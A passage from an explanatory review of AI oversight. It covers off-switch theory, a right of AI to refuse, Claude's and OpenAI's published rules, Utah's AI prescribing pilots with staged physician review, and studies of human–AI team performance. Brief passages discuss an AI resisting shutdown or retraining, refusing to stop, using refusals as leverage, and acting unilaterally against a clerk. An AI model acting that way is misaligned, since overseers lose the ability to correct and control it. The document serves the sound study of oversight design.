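In the proof, the person's expected reward is the sum of Φ and a remainder. If the AI doesn't lose by playing, Φ doesn't fall. By the ask-burden assumption, the remainder doesn't fall either, so the expected reward can't fall.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. The easiest way to satisfy them is to give the AI and the person identical rewards, which makes anything good for the AI good for the person by definition. Overman and Bayati present the assumptions as specifications that a designer should meet, which is reasonable, but meeting them requires solving much of the problem of giving an AI the right goals.

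They also prove a weaker result for players who share a reward apart from private differences of at most κ at each step. When the AI gains by playing, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of a reward that comes one step later, relative to an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, which they used to train an agent in a simple grid world, the maximum loss is 400κ. Small disagreements at each step could therefore add up to a large loss over a long task.

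Their more realistic test used 144 simulated tasks, such as granting guests access to a smart lock under ambiguous instructions. They trained two copies of a language model, one to act as the AI and one as the person, and gave both the same reward for avoiding harm without unnecessary checking. In risky situations, the AI asked 99.4% of the time and the "person" oversaw 99.8% of the time. In safe situations, these rates fell to 3.9% and 2.7%.

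This shows that the two roles can learn to coordinate. But no human took part, and the simulation assumed that oversight worked whenever both sides chose it. People get tired and approve things they shouldn't, as the coding experiments found, so these rates are weak evidence of how well a human overseer would do.

### A right to refuse

None of these models gives the AI a right to refuse something the person wants, as consensus would. Aghion and Tirole briefly defend a similar right for employees, arguing that contracts or the law should protect them from having to carry out orders they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river.

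A right to refuse is much weaker than a right to act. If a payment agent can only decline to pay an invoice, the worst result is an unpaid bill, and the clerk can still pay it by hand. An agent free to act on its own judgment could freeze the company's account or report the clerk to the police, and a mistake could do far more damage. In the off-switch game, refusing leaves the person with a payoff of zero, while acting leaves them with U, which may be a very large negative number.

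This argument assumes that doing nothing is fairly safe, which isn't true if an aircraft is diving or a database is halfway through an update. It also doesn't apply to a refusal to stop, because an AI that refuses to stop is continuing to act. Mutual consent therefore makes sense for starting a task, but the person should be able to end it without the AI's consent.

The published rules for the leading models follow roughly this pattern. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to act as a "conscientious objector" and decline tasks it judges sufficiently unethical. Claude can also raise concerns, suggest alternatives or ask for further authorisation, but it must not express disagreement through deception or sabotage, or by resisting shutdown or retraining. The constitution says Claude should refuse in order to avoid taking part, rather than to steer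 the outcome, and warns against using refusals as leverage.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also has models refuse some requests. Its 2025 versions barred them from adopting goals of their own such as self-preservation or evading shutdown, and from acting as enforcers of law or morality. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the current version is founded on faithfulness to human intent and keeps models subject to human oversight.

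Under both sets of rules, models should accept being stopped even when they are confident they are right. This approach is closer to Nayebi's ranking of values than to designs in which an AI defers because it is uncertain. The rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way.

Neither company's rules create consensus in the full sense, in which the agent's refusal would also stop the clerk from paying. When Claude declines, users lose only Claude's help and can do the task themselves or with another tool. But if a company comes to rely on one AI system for all its payments, a refusal may stop the payment in practice, giving the AI real authority to block it without any formal right to do so.

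### Writing rules for when an AI may act alone

Holmström's cap limits what an agent may do, but people can also limit when it may act. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested this on content moderation, where there are far more comments than people can read.

In one study, researchers asked 240 online workers to write at least ten keyword rules each. For most participants, the system reported a comment only if it contained one of their chosen words and an AI also classified it as toxic. A comparison group had no AI, so their rules reported every comment that contained a chosen word. Half of the participants worked with Wikipedia comments, similar to those used to train the AI, and half with Reddit comments, which were unlike the training data.

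The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On both sites, the AI and the rules together were more precise than the AI alone. On Wikipedia, they were also more precise than the rules people wrote without an AI. The word "you" shows why the combination can work. It would be useless as a rule by itself, but the AI was good at distinguishing insults from ordinary uses, so people could rely on its judgment for the many comments containing the word.

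On Reddit, the combination was no better than rules written without the AI. The AI was much weaker there, and about two in five of the comments it rated very likely to be toxic were harmless. Some participants saw a list of the words that most influenced the AI. The list helped them write rules faster, but on Reddit their rules were less precise than those of people without the AI, apparently because it led them to choose common swear words that often appear in harmless comments.

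Delegation by rules therefore worked best where the AI was already reliable, but people need such rules most where it is unreliable. The test also did not account for toxic comments that fell outside the rules. Missing such cases is tolerable for volunteer moderators, who can't catch everything, but not for someone checking payments or mammograms.

This early test used crowdworkers rather than experienced moderators, and later evidence on AI agents is less encouraging. In Yan's 2026 experiment, rules people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than asking them about individual actions did. Alternatively, a machine can learn which cases to pass to people, so nobody has to write the rules.

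Agents' actions are harder to describe in advance than toxic comments. Participants in Lai and colleagues' study could also search thousands of real comments and see how the AI rated them before adopting a rule, while someone writing rules for a new agent may have no such examples. A useful next experiment would let people test their rules on an agent's past actions before relying on them.

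## AI prescribing in Utah: reducing a doctor's checks in stages

One way to find out whether an AI should have more freedom is to check all its decisions at first, then fewer as its record grows. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults who haven't visited a doctor.

Prescribing normally requires a licence. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a state agency can relax such rules for one AI product for a limited period, but only together with the agency that regulates the profession. The state agency can't relax federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether federal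 regulators should have reviewed it first.

### Three stages and one fixed limit

Patients give a medical history and upload photographs of their face, and the AI chooses from a list of treatments that people approved beforehand, all applied to the skin. Patients with severe acne must see a human clinician. The physician's role shrinks in three stages.

| Stage | What the physician does | Arrangement | If the physician does nothing |
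|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes out | Approval gate | No prescription |
| Up to about the 500th | Reviews every prescription afterwards, daily | Correction afterwards | The patient gets the treatment |
| From then on | Reviews a sample each week | Correction afterwards, for a few | The patient gets the treatment |

Reports differ on the size of the second stage. Sunil (2026) writes in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that it covers the first 500 prescriptions, but Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that it covers roughly the next 500 patients (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

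The biggest change in authority comes after the hundredth patient, when the AI no longer needs anyone's approval. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the pilot goes from level 5 to level 7, skipping level 6, which gives a human limited time to veto an action. Nolla could have delayed each prescription by a few hours to give a physician time to cancel it.

For acne, though, a daily review can do much of what a veto would. Treatment takes weeks, so a physician who notices a mistake the next day can stop the treatment after one or two applications. This is too late for a patient who has an allergic reaction the first night, and review works less well in the third stage, when a physician may see the prescription a week later or never.

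The list of treatments stays the same at every stage, and it probably does more for safety than any of the reviews. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, is a capsule, and the list excludes capsules, so the AI can't prescribe it even if it misjudges a patient and a tired reviewer misses the mistake. But the list can't prevent a wrong diagnosis, so someone whose rash isn't acne could still get an acne cream and put off finding out what the rash is.

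### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah had already started a similar pilot in January 2026 with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The AI checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or bottle, and a database of prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, a physician takes over. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

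Doctronic's limits are much wider than Nolla's. The AI can't start a new treatment or renew controlled substances, but it can renew more than 170 medicines, including blood thinners such as apixaban. A wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause serious bleeding, while a poorly chosen acne cream will usually just irritate the skin. But a clinician has already chosen each drug Doctronic renews, whereas Nolla's AI makes the first choice.

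The stages are also longer. Physicians approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians still approved everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about six or seven that a physician wouldn't have renewed in the same way.

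Those six or seven weren't necessarily errors. In an earlier comparison that Doctronic cites in its proposal, the AI and human clinicians disagreed on the main diagnosis in 19% of 500 urgent-care cases, and expert reviewers preferred the AI's answer in 36% of the disagreements. The 91% figure could also be too high, because the reviewing physicians work with Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review.

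Doctors on the state's medical licensing board wanted the pilot stopped. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). News From The States reports that the state refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still approving every renewal. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the AI.

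That was a fair defence of the first stage, but it provides little evidence about the second. If physicians must approve each renewal, the absence of harm reflects both the AI's work and theirs. To judge how the AI would do alone, the state needs to know which renewals the physicians stopped and how serious those mistakes would have been.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians check the AI's first 100 prescriptions and find no serious errors. The true error rate might still be above zero, because even a flawed system can have a lucky run. If the AI makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

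(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The bound is about 3% for 100 cases and about 0.6% for 500. A rate of 0.6% would still mean six serious errors in every 1,000 prescriptions. The true rate may be far lower, but 500 cases without a serious error are too few to show that.

The bound also applies only if the record contains no serious errors. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. If physicians object to four of the first 100 prescriptions, the upper bound on the rate of objections is about 9%. The result therefore depends heavily on which objections count as serious errors, and the people counting should decide this before they start.

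The calculation further assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, a clean record is compatible with twice the error rate.

| Share of serious errors that reviewers notice | Upper bound after 100 clean cases | Upper bound after 500 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Half | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| One in five | 14.8% | 3.0% |

Physicians should catch more than one in five errors on a common skin condition, but nobody can calculate that share from a clean record, because the errors they miss don't appear in it. Reviewers can miss errors partly because they may see only what the AI collected. If the AI never asked about another medicine, the written case can look sound. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered a related question, whether Doctronic's AI should have to consult patients' existing health records.

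A clean record is also evidence only about patients like those in it. In an invented example, 2% of the first 500 patients have a condition that looks like acne, and the AI has a 10% chance of making a serious error with each of them. There is a 35% chance that it makes no serious errors with these ten patients. If advertising later raises the share of such patients to 20%, the overall rate of serious errors rises from 0.2% to 2%, more than three times the bound that the clean record seemed to guarantee. Nolla's medical adviser hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, and results from adults wouldn't settle whether that is safe.

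Updating the AI creates a similar gap. Doctronic's proposal includes "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes to train the AI. This may well improve it, but part of its record would then come from an earlier version. A company can rerun old cases to check whether the new version still handles them, but this can't show how the update affects situations those cases don't include. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, which would be a useful set to rerun.

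### Harms too rare to see

Small samples are worst at finding harms that are rare but serious. The table assumes that reviewers recognise the harm whenever they see it.

| How often the harm occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 cases | Chance in 500 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | about 30,000 |

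By the end of Nolla's second stage, physicians will probably have seen any serious problem that affects one patient in 100, but probably not one that affects one in 1,000.

Reviewing only a sample makes rare harms even slower to find. If Doctronic's physicians review 5% of renewals, they need to see about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a one-in-10,000 harm, and by then the AI will have issued about 600,000. A random sample is good for estimating how often common errors happen, but it is a poor way to catch a particular dangerous prescription because physicians never review 19 out of 20 renewals.

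Other people may notice problems sooner. Doctronic has to report complaints and any harm it learns of. Nolla's patients check in weekly, so those who aren't improving can move to a human clinician. These check-ins measure what happened to the patient rather than what a reviewer thought of the prescription, but they miss people who stop using the app.

### When reviewers stop finding mistakes

As an AI improves, its reviewers find fewer errors and have less reason to check carefully. The testers who supervised coding agents caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start, and a physician reviewing the four-hundredth routine acne case may also miss an error they would have caught earlier.

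Reviewing an AI's work after the fact can also discourage the reviewers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. The researchers added a filter for finding conversations worth reviewing and a way to share them with colleagues. Both helped, but the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. They had some reason to, because the team used it to update the assistant only once. The study didn't measure how many mistakes the tutors missed, so it doesn't show how much safety suffers.

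Inattention can also make the AI look better. One of Doctronic's main benchmarks is how often physicians agree with its AI, and a physician who approves everything without reading agrees every time. A rising agreement rate may therefore mean that the AI is improving or that the reviewers are getting tired. Having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, or adding a few known errors to the queue, would help distinguish the two. Outside reviewers would also help. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which governs Nolla's pilot, lets auditors vetted by the office check anonymised data.

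### Keeping approval but making it quicker

An AI system can also save physicians' time while keeping the approval gate. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers tested this approach with a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, their experimental medical chatbot. It interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It then drafts a summary, a diagnosis and a plan, and a primary care physician later edits the draft and makes the decision. This resembles Nolla's first stage, except that the physician's review is permanent and the system covers a much wider range of illnesses.

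The study used 60 invented scenarios, with actors playing the patients over text chat. It compared the AI with two groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the other of primary care physicians. Both groups interviewed patients under the same restrictions as the AI and also handed their notes to a supervising physician. Assessors who didn't know which group had done the work rated the AI's interviews, summaries and proposed plans above those of both groups. The final decisions, after the supervising physician's edits, were also better with the AI.

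Physicians spent less time supervising the AI than physicians in earlier research had spent on full consultations. This comparison is weaker than the others because it is between two studies, not between groups in the same study. The human groups were also at a disadvantage because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice. The researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates these groups.

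The final decisions may also have improved mainly because the drafts were better. The study is good evidence for letting an AI prepare the case, but weaker evidence that a physician reading a polished draft would catch a mistake stated confidently in it. The patient still has to wait for the physician, which is the delay Utah hopes to remove.

### Earning autonomy, and losing it

The case for loosening checks in stages is that supervision is most valuable when people know least about the system. Medicine already works this way in places, as when junior doctors treat patients under supervision before they practise alone, or drug trials begin with a few volunteers. If an AI performs well, having a physician approve every routine prescription indefinitely would take time that sicker patients need. It would also prevent anyone from learning how the AI performs alone. Nolla's second stage gathers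 that evidence while a physician still reads every case, which seems better than going straight from approving every prescription to reviewing a sample.

Sunil reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for doctors. Junior doctors have to pass assessments, but the published descriptions of both pilots define the stages by numbers of patients. Doctronic's agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often the AI agrees with physicians and how often pharmacists refer a renewal, but sets no pass mark for them. None of the benchmarks measures harm to patients, which Doctronic must report separately.

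It is also unclear what would bring the checks back. Factories have used rules for this for decades. Under ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting batches of goods, inspectors who reject two out of five consecutive batches must switch to stricter inspection, and they return to normal only after accepting five in a row. A prescribing pilot could similarly return to physician approval after a serious error, a major update or a change in who can enrol. The rule would have to ignore ordinary differences of opinion, because physicians who reviewed 50 prescriptions a week and disagreed with 4% of them would disagree twice in an average week.

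Doctronic's agreement has no such rule. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan isn't good enough. The state can also require extra safeguards, or end the pilot at any time for any reason. Officials could use these powers to restore approval for every renewal, but no agreed level of error would oblige them to act.

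Nolla's agreement makes the company's safety protocol harder to tighten, because any amendment needs the signatures of all the parties, including Nolla. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm that the AI causes. That gives Nolla a financial reason to bring back checks itself, if someone notices the harm and traces it to the prescription.

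## Human–AI teams: when working together beats working alone

Utah's pilot programs reduce the doctor's role as the AI builds a track record. Human–AI teams instead keep the person involved, in the hope that the two will do better together than either could alone. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) traces this hope to Joseph Licklider, an American computing pioneer who wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, but notes that few studies have demonstrated it so far.

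Researchers distinguish synergy, in which a team does better than either member alone, from augmentation, in which it does better than the person alone but not the AI alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly alone, and 70% with help from an AI that gets 80% right by itself. The AI has augmented the doctor, but it would have diagnosed more cases correctly without the doctor.

### Three things called partnership

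Experiments on human–AI teams test at least three ways of working:

- advice, where the AI suggests an answer and the person decides
- division of labour, where each does a different part of the work or handles different cases
- exchange, where the two go back and forth and each can change course in response to the other

Only exchange is a full partnership. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) set an even stricter standard, reserving "collaboration" for people and AI agents that share authority and make joint decisions over a long period. Most experiments fall well short of that standard, and the great majority test advice.

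### The average team loses to its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The table gives average differences in standard deviations so results on different scales can be combined.

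| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, when creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, when the person was stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
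| Same, when the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, people did better with AI than alone, but the teams did not outperform the better of the two working alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. In one of the experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake got 55% right, the AI got 73%, and the two together got 69%. With the same interface and an AI that was also 73% accurate, people classifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

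Part of the average loss may come from the method of comparison. The researchers compared each team with whichever of the person and the AI had scored higher in that experiment, sometimes by luck, whereas an employer has to choose between them before seeing the results. The bias from luck should be small where the gap between person and AI is wide, so it can't explain most of the −0.54.

Most of these systems were classifiers rather than today's generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems. They use AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results, so the analysis can update automatically. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Human–AI teams still performed better than people working alone, by 0.53, and still performed worse than the better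 of the person and the AI alone, by 0.35.

Only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which usually appears long after the models it tested. But a new set of studies on a different kind of AI had the same result, so the loss wasn't limited to old classifiers.

Teams came closer to synergy when they divided the work. In the earlier review, only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. In the newer review, the advantage of dividing the work is statistically significant (p = 0.031). However, the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and tasks that are easy to divide may also differ from other tasks in other ways.

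### What a team has to get right

A hospital can't tell from an average whether its own human–AI team will work. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives conditions that a team can check using its own records. The analysis starts with whether the human and the AI are each right on each case before their answers are combined. The example below uses 100 invented cases.

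| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 65 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 5 |

The person alone scores 75 and the AI alone scores 85. If the team keeps every answer on which the two agree, it gets 65 cases right and five wrong, and the rest of its score depends on how it resolves the 30 disagreements.

Suppose the person sticks to their own answer in six of the ten cases where only they are right, and adopts the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 where only the AI is right. The team scores 65 + 6 + 12 = 83, which is better than the person's 75 but worse than the AI's 85, because the person corrected six of the AI's errors but rejected eight of its correct answers. If the person instead adopts the AI's answer in 18 of those 20 cases, the team scores 89.

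In general, for a team that keeps agreed answers:

team − AI = (AI errors corrected) − (correct AI answers spoiled)

team − person = (person's errors corrected) − (person's correct answers abandoned)

Synergy requires the team to perform better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If the AI is stronger than the person, the team only has to beat the AI, because it will then also beat the person.

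The number of cases that only one member gets right limits how much any team can gain, whether it pairs a person with an AI or two radiologists reading the same mammogram. Here the ceiling is 95. A more accurate AI raises the team's starting point, but it also leaves the person with fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that they could wrongly change.

### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical studies of AI advice. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final decision. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

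| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Own correct answers kept when the AI was wrong | Correct AI answers adopted when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
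| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

Synergy appeared in the last three rows but not in the first four, where the AI was clearly stronger. The paper calls this failure the dominance trap and argues that it happens because a strong AI can discourage people from looking for its mistakes, so they stop correcting them.

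In the four failures, clinicians did worse than the AI alone because they rejected most of its good advice. They were still using their own judgement, since they kept at least 85% of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. The radiologists reading knee scans ignored the AI in 84% of the cases where it could have corrected them. This is the opposite of automation bias, and telling those radiologists to be more sceptical would have made their performance worse.

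The person's initial accuracy also matters. Clinicians adopted the AI's corrections at about the same rate for ulcerative colitis as for inflamed lesions, and were slightly worse at keeping their own correct answers for colitis. They still achieved synergy on colitis because their initial answers were more often right when the AI was wrong. This fits the pattern in the 2024 review.

In the spinal X-ray study, clinicians sometimes gave a final answer that differed from the one they and the AI had initially agreed on. They reached the right answer in 10 of the 14 cases that both they and the AI had initially got wrong, and the wrong answer in 16 of the 177 that both had got right. This net loss of six cases was small compared with the gains from resolving disagreements well. However, the study covered only 288 decisions, and five of the other studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may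 not have resembled a real system's.

### Doctors with and without AI

Most trials of medical AI compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't, which tests augmentation. In the most recent trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses.

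The correct diagnosis was on the list in 62.3% of consultations without the AI and 74.6% with it. The doctor's first choice was correct in 47.8% of consultations without the AI and 57% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the AI.

When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Some cases mislead both people and AI, so the 17-point difference is a better estimate of the harm than the 55.8%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

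The comparison favours the AI because the doctors without it couldn't look anything up. The study also doesn't report how the AI scored alone, so it can't show that doctors and the AI together do better than the AI by itself. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

Two smaller studies did measure the AI alone. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* used five cases, on which doctors scored 29.0 points alone and 33.6 with AI, while the AI alone averaged 33.8. Using AI improved the doctors' scores considerably, but doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone.

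In the other study, AI drafted written explanations about end-of-life care and doctors revised them. According to *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals gave scores of 4 or more to an estimated 85% of the revised texts, compared with 65% of those doctors wrote alone and 53% of those the AI wrote alone. This is synergy, which the reviews would lead us to expect on a creative task with divided work. But the study took place at a single centre and measured opinions of the texts rather than their effect on families.

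*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the best-known trial, from 2024, in which researchers randomly gave some of 50 doctors a language model alongside their usual reference sources. These doctors could ask the model anything, so exchange was possible. They scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for the doctors without the model, which is no clear difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Much like the radiologists with the knee scans, the doctors gained almost nothing from using a model that was better at diagnosis than they were.

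### What a large AI lead leaves for the person

The gap between AI and doctors has since grown. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in *Science* which found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases. In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials.

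Сизов's InternetUA report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), points out that the doctors were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such cases. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%, according to 박's iNews24 report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026).

None of these scores comes from a team, but they limit how well a team could do by combining final answers. If the doctors' errors on the hard cases are independent of the AI's, then out of 100 such cases, only the AI would be right on about 53 and only the doctor on about six. Even if the doctor correctly overruled the AI on all six, the team would beat the AI alone only if the doctor rejected no more than five of the AI's 53 correct answers.

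Doctors who adopted 81% of the AI's corrections, the best rate in the seven clinical studies, would still get ten cases wrong that the AI got right. The team would score about 79, compared with 83 for the AI alone. Doctors have more to add on the emergency cases, where they would be right on about nine that the AI would get wrong.

A doctor whose best policy is to accept nearly everything the AI suggests has formal authority but little real authority. The doctor is still useful, because these simulations provided any finding on request, while in a clinic someone has to examine the patient, notice that the history doesn't fit, and find out which treatment the patient would accept. This is a stronger argument for dividing the work, with the doctor supplying what the AI can't observe, than for having the doctor check the AI's diagnosis.

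*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that clinics should test whether doctors with AI outperform doctors without it, rather than compare AI with doctors. That was a reasonable standard when AI was weaker. Once AI is far better than doctors, a team can pass this test easily and still give patients worse diagnoses than the AI would alone. Trials therefore need to compare doctors alone, AI alone, and doctors with AI. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which could provide some of that evidence.

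### Learning to defer

If people often make the wrong choice when they disagree with an AI, a machine could decide who answers which case. Researchers call this learning to defer, and Campagner and colleagues credit Madras and colleagues with first analysing it, in 2018. In outline, it works like this:

1. Researchers collect past cases with the correct answer, the AI's answer and the person's answer.
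2. They train a model to estimate, for each new case, how likely the AI and the person are to be right.
3. The system passes the case to the person if the person's estimated advantage is large enough to justify their time. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

Suppose the AI that scores 85 out of 100 hands a person the 20 cases it is least sure about, of which it would have got 11 right. It gets 74 of the other 80 right. If the person gets 15 of the 20 right, which is their usual rate, the total is 89, and they have looked at only a fifth of the cases. But if those cases are hard for people too and the person gets only 11 right, the total is still 85 and the person's time was wasted.

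This is a division of labour by case, and it avoids the main weakness of advice, since the person never gets a chance to spoil a correct answer that the AI has kept. It has weaknesses of its own:

- The person doesn't see the cases that the AI gets wrong with confidence, which may be the ones where a second opinion would help most.
- The training data describe particular people, so the estimates may not suit a new colleague, or the same colleague after a year of seeing only difficult cases.
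- De Toni and colleagues have shown that finding the best way to complement a person by deferring is computationally infeasible in general, so real systems have to settle for approximations.
- One of the two produces the whole answer, so neither can build on what the other has noticed.

Team performance also depends on the AI reporting lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong. In a trivia tournament run by Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026), the AI systems' stated confidence was almost no help in picking the right answer when people and AI disagreed. A system that used that confidence to decide whose answer to accept would have done little better than a coin toss.

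### Working it out together

The main evidence for exchange comes from Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). They analysed data from 667 people who answered maths, physics and moral reasoning questions, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models.

Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, enough to beat GPT-4o alone. Working with Llama raised them by 16 points, even though Llama alone scored lower than the average person. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

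Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received written advice and explanations but couldn't reply. Teams in that experiment did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

The people, tasks and AI systems all differed, so this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of conversation compared with advice. Asking a follow-up question also gives the AI another attempt, so some of the apparent synergy may come from the AI doing better on its second try. Both models are also old, and a current one would probably get most of these questions right alone, leaving people much less to add.

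The most durable finding may be that the people who did best alone weren't always those who did best with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in the ability to work with AI is unrelated to ability at the task. People who were better at working out what the AI knew also got better answers from it. An employer who picks overseers only for their expertise may therefore overlook people who would do the job better.

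Gor and colleagues tested two arrangements in a tournament with the same 23 experienced quiz players, who drafted AI teammates. On some questions, the AI could answer for the team without asking, unless the players had muted it beforehand. Muting is control rather than partnership, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by using it than they would have by leaving their AI on throughout. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost the team points.

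On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, discussed them and gave a final answer. Together, people and AI did better than either alone. The players passed up a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where they could have adopted one, and gave up a correct answer of their own because of the AI in 1.7%. But when one of the AIs repeated the players' own wrong answer, they passed up a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

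Teams also found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the people nor the AI had started with it. This is the clearest sign of what discussion can add, because no rule for choosing between two finished answers could have produced it. However, the organisers had commissioned questions that exploited the different weaknesses of people and AI, so ordinary work should offer less synergy.

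There is less evidence on whole projects. In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), Shao and colleagues had people and AI agents plan trips, analyse tables and write literature reviews in a shared workspace, where either could act or send a message at any time. Among the tasks that the pairs finished, users preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone for 86% of the trips, 74% of the analyses and 66% of the reviews. The preference was probably strongest for trips because an agent working alone can't know what the traveller would enjoy.

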